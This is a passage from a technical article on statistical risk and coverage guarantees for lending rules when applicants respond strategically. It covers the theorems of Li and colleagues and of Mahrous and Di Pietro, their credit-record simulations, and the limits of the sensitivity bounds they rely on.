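The theorem of Li and colleagues requires the distribution of losses to move by at most $\gamma$, in earth mover's distance, per unit change in the setting that people respond to, when the cut-off the lender uses for counting losses stays fixed. If $\tau\ge\gamma$, the loss varies continuously with $\lambda$, and each sample is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every deployed setting has a true loss of at most $\alpha$. The final setting also has a loss of at least $\alpha-\Delta\alpha$, where the lender chooses $\Delta\alpha$, so the algorithm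 doesn't stop while it is still far too cautious.

The proof adds up the possible errors. The true loss of the new setting, on the population it induces, is at most its loss on the current population plus $\gamma$ times the size of the step. Its loss on the current population is at most the sample average plus $c$. The algorithm chooses the step so that the sample average, $c$ and $\tau$ times the size of the step add up to at most $\alpha$. Since $\tau$ is at least $\gamma$, the true loss is also at most $\alpha$. The lender divides the permitted chance of failure $\delta$ among the largest number of rounds the algorithm could need.

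Li and colleagues tested this on a public set of credit records. A model predicts each applicant's chance of a serious delinquency. The lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted chance is low enough and sends the rest to human reviewers. Simulated applicants lower their predicted chance by 0.3 whenever that is enough to get automatic approval. The loss is the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and then become delinquent. The limit on this loss was 0.3, with 2,000 new cases a round and a permitted failure rate of 10%.

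In the simulated data, $\gamma$ was at most 1.38. This bound is the share of applicants who become delinquent (0.432) times the highest density of predictions among them (3.20), and it doesn't depend on the size of the applicants' shift. The final loss stayed within the limit when $\tau$ was above 1.38, and also for some smaller values, such as 0.5. As $\tau$ decreased, the failure rate passed 10% only somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. The theoretical bound was therefore several times stricter than this case needed.

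The limit was lenient. In Li and colleagues' balanced data, about 43% of applicants become delinquent, and a limit of 0.3 lets the lender automatically approve about 70% of those. In the full dataset only 6.4% become delinquent, so even approving everyone would meet the limit. They therefore ran a second version that limits the average loss among the worst tenth of cases. It needed 10,000 new cases a round, and the condition on $\tau$ became ten times as strict relative to $\gamma$.

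### Guarantees at a stable rule

Mahrous and Di Pietro want a guarantee for the population at a stable rule, because institutions retrain deployed systems until they settle. They measure sensitivity by a number $L$ such that the total variation distance between the populations induced by two rules is at most $L$ times the distance between the rules. They prove that if a lender retrains until its rule is within $\varepsilon$ of a stable rule and then calibrates on fresh data, its coverage at the stable rule is at least $1-\alpha-L\varepsilon$. With $L=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a target of 90%, coverage is at least 85%.

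They also prove that if $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the chosen coverage at the stable rule and useful prediction sets for every population with that sensitivity. The proof constructs two worlds that look almost the same but have very different stable rules. Suppose a bank learns from 10,000 loans to predict the share of borrowers who will default. In one world, the true default rate is always 0.005 percentage points above the predicted rate, up to a ceiling just short of 100%. In the other, it is always 0.005 points below, down to a floor just above zero. Whatever the bank predicts, the two worlds differ by at most one expected default in 10,000 loans, so the bank can't tell which one it is in.

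The only stable prediction is the ceiling in the first world, where almost everyone defaults, and the floor in the second, where almost everyone repays. A useful set with 90% coverage at the stable rule therefore has to be "will default" in the first world and "will repay" in the second. A bank that can't tell the worlds apart must either be wrong in one of them or give both labels. Collecting more loans doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of loans there is a pair of worlds too alike to tell apart. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulation of this case, the method failed in every run with 5,000 samples or more, almost always by giving both labels.

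The theorem doesn't rule out success for a lender with a sensitivity of 1 or more, or guarantees for a rule already in use. If the bank predicts a 5% default rate and leaves the prediction alone, about 5% of borrowers will default in either world, and "will repay" is right 95% of the time. The bank has a problem only if it keeps refitting its prediction to the latest average. Mahrous and Di Pietro also mention a 2025 result by Perdomo that, however strong the feedback is, an institution can always achieve a weaker property: predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies across many subgroups. A bank that predicts 50% in this example would be accurate, because almost exactly 50% of borrowers would default, but neither "will repay" nor "will default" alone would give it 90% coverage.

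Below a sensitivity of 1 the guarantee is possible but takes more data. Suppose the default rate is 0.9% plus 0.9 times the predicted rate in one world, and 1.1% plus 0.9 times the predicted rate in the other. The stable default rates are 9% and 11%, so "will repay" meets a 90% target in the first world and misses it in the second. For any given prediction, however, the two worlds differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The feedback has made the difference at the stable rule ten times larger than the one the bank can observe, and measuring something ten times more finely takes a hundred times as much data. In general, the amount of data needed grows as

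$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2},$$

which is 4 times as much at $L=0.5$ and 100 times as much at $L=0.9$.

Their simulations roughly follow this formula. By their fitted line, getting within two percentage points of the target coverage took about 200 samples without feedback, 525 at $L=0.5$ and 1,290 at $L=0.7$. The requirement at $L=0.7$ is about six times the requirement without feedback, whereas the formula alone would give eleven times, because part of the sample requirement is the same at every sensitivity.

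They also ran a test on the credit records that Li and colleagues used, with simulated manipulation and a coverage target of 90%. The coverage of ranges calibrated on the original records fell well below 90% as the manipulation grew stronger, while their width hardly changed. The new method retrains for several rounds, discards the early rules, averages the later ones and calibrates the average on fresh data. Its coverage stayed close to 90%, but its ranges were much wider when manipulation was strong. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement in coverage came from retraining, because the ordinary method used neither retraining nor fresh data, and fresh data alone would have restored coverage for any deployed rule.

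A guarantee that holds at the stable rule is also less useful if the rule is poor, like the threshold of 70 where the lender's retraining stopped.

### A bound nobody has certified

Li and colleagues note that $\gamma$ is usually unknown and suggest using knowledge of the problem to choose a high enough $\tau$. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating $L$ from pilot deployments. But a pilot measures only how the response changes between the rules the lender tries, and the theorems require a bound that holds for all the rules the lender might use.

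Suppose the lender whose applicants can climb 20 points tries thresholds of 90 and 85. It finds that no defaulters get loans at either, because nobody below 65 can reach 85. If it concludes that people don't respond and sets $\tau$ to zero, the algorithm will lower the threshold in a single step from 85 to 56, where only 4% of applicants in the old records are defaulters who would get loans. After people respond to the new threshold, the figure rises to 24%, nearly five times the limit.

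The value of $L$ also depends on how the lender measures the distance between rules. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, $L$ is the effect of a loan on the borrower's chance of repaying, times the density of applicants near the threshold. If the effect is 0.2 and scores are spread evenly, $L$ is 0.2 when scores run from 0 to 1 and 0.002 when the same scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Comparing $L$ with 1 is therefore meaningful only if a change in the population moves the refitted rule by no more than the size of that change. This holds for a predicted default rate, which can't change by more than the total variation distance, but it needn't hold for a threshold, because a small change in the data can move the best threshold a long way.

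Some AI safety researchers face a similar problem with a family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI, which aims to build AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The stepwise lender has a small version of all three, with the sensitivity bound as its world model, the limit on losses as its specification and the theorem as its proof. If people can learn how an AI system makes decisions and change what they do, its world model has to include their response. Otherwise the proof may be correct but not apply to the population the system is used on.

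### Responses that jump at a threshold

The standard model of applicants violates the sensitivity bounds. Suppose the lender publishes a cut-off of 70 and people can climb 20 points. Applicants with true scores between 50 and 70 all present exactly 70, and half of them will default. If the lender publishes 69.9 instead, the climbers all present 69.9. A cut-off of exactly 70 would approve defaulters amounting to 10% of all applicants in the first population and none in the second. Changing the published cut-off by a tenth of a point has therefore moved the loss by 10 percentage points, and an even smaller change would move it just as much, so no finite $\gamma$ is large enough. The total variation distance between the two populations is at least 20%, because a fifth of all applicants have moved from one exact score to another, so no finite $L$ is large enough either.

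Li and colleagues avoid this problem by having each simulated applicant lower their predicted risk by the same 0.3, instead of stopping at the cut-off. Individuals still jump, but their final scores are spread out, so a small change in the rule affects only a narrow band of people. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's worked example, everyone shifts by an amount that changes smoothly with the rule. They infer a bound on $L$ from this smoothness, but smoothness alone doesn't guarantee one. If many people have the same value of a feature, moving them all by a tiny amount changes the population a lot in total variation but very little in earth mover's distance.

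The algorithm of Li and colleagues would have worked for the lender in the table above, even though the theorem doesn't cover that case. The algorithm only lowers the threshold, so people who bunch at the old threshold are above the new one. The old records therefore include them among the people the new rule would approve.

Real responses are probably smoother than the standard model implies. If people misjudge the threshold by a random amount, as Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest, they no longer bunch at a single score, and a finite bound on sensitivity becomes possible. For example, if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, moving the threshold by one point changes the population by at most 8% in total variation. An institution could therefore also get a sensitivity bound from the survey of people's guesses that Jagadeesan and colleagues propose, if it assumes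 that people respond rationally to what they believe.

### Samples that are less informative than they look

All of these methods, including the one that uses only fresh data, assume that the cases in a sample are independent or at least interchangeable with future ones. But applicants who follow the same adviser may all respond in the same way. If 2,000 applicants come in groups of 20 that always respond identically, the sample is equivalent to only about 100 independent cases, and the margin for sampling error should be about 4.5 times as wide. The copied poverty interviews in Colombia are an extreme example of such shared responses.

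Fresh data also have to include the outcomes of people the rule turns away. Li and colleagues assume that the lender sees a labelled sample drawn from everyone in each round, including the first, when nobody gets automatic approval. In their set-up, human reviewers handle the applications, so the lender would learn who repays only if the reviewers approved a representative share. The lender could instead approve a small random share of applicants, as in Hutton and colleagues' algorithm, and give those cases more weight when it estimates the loss.

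The experiments of Csillag and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Mahrous and Di Pietro also used responses computed from a formula. When real people in Nairobi responded to a published rule, the fitted model greatly overestimated the damage from gaming. A family of responses built on that model would probably have been too broad, so the guarantee would have held but the prediction sets would have been wider than necessary. If the model had underestimated how much people respond, the guarantee would have been false, and the lender would have found out only from data it collected after publishing the rule.
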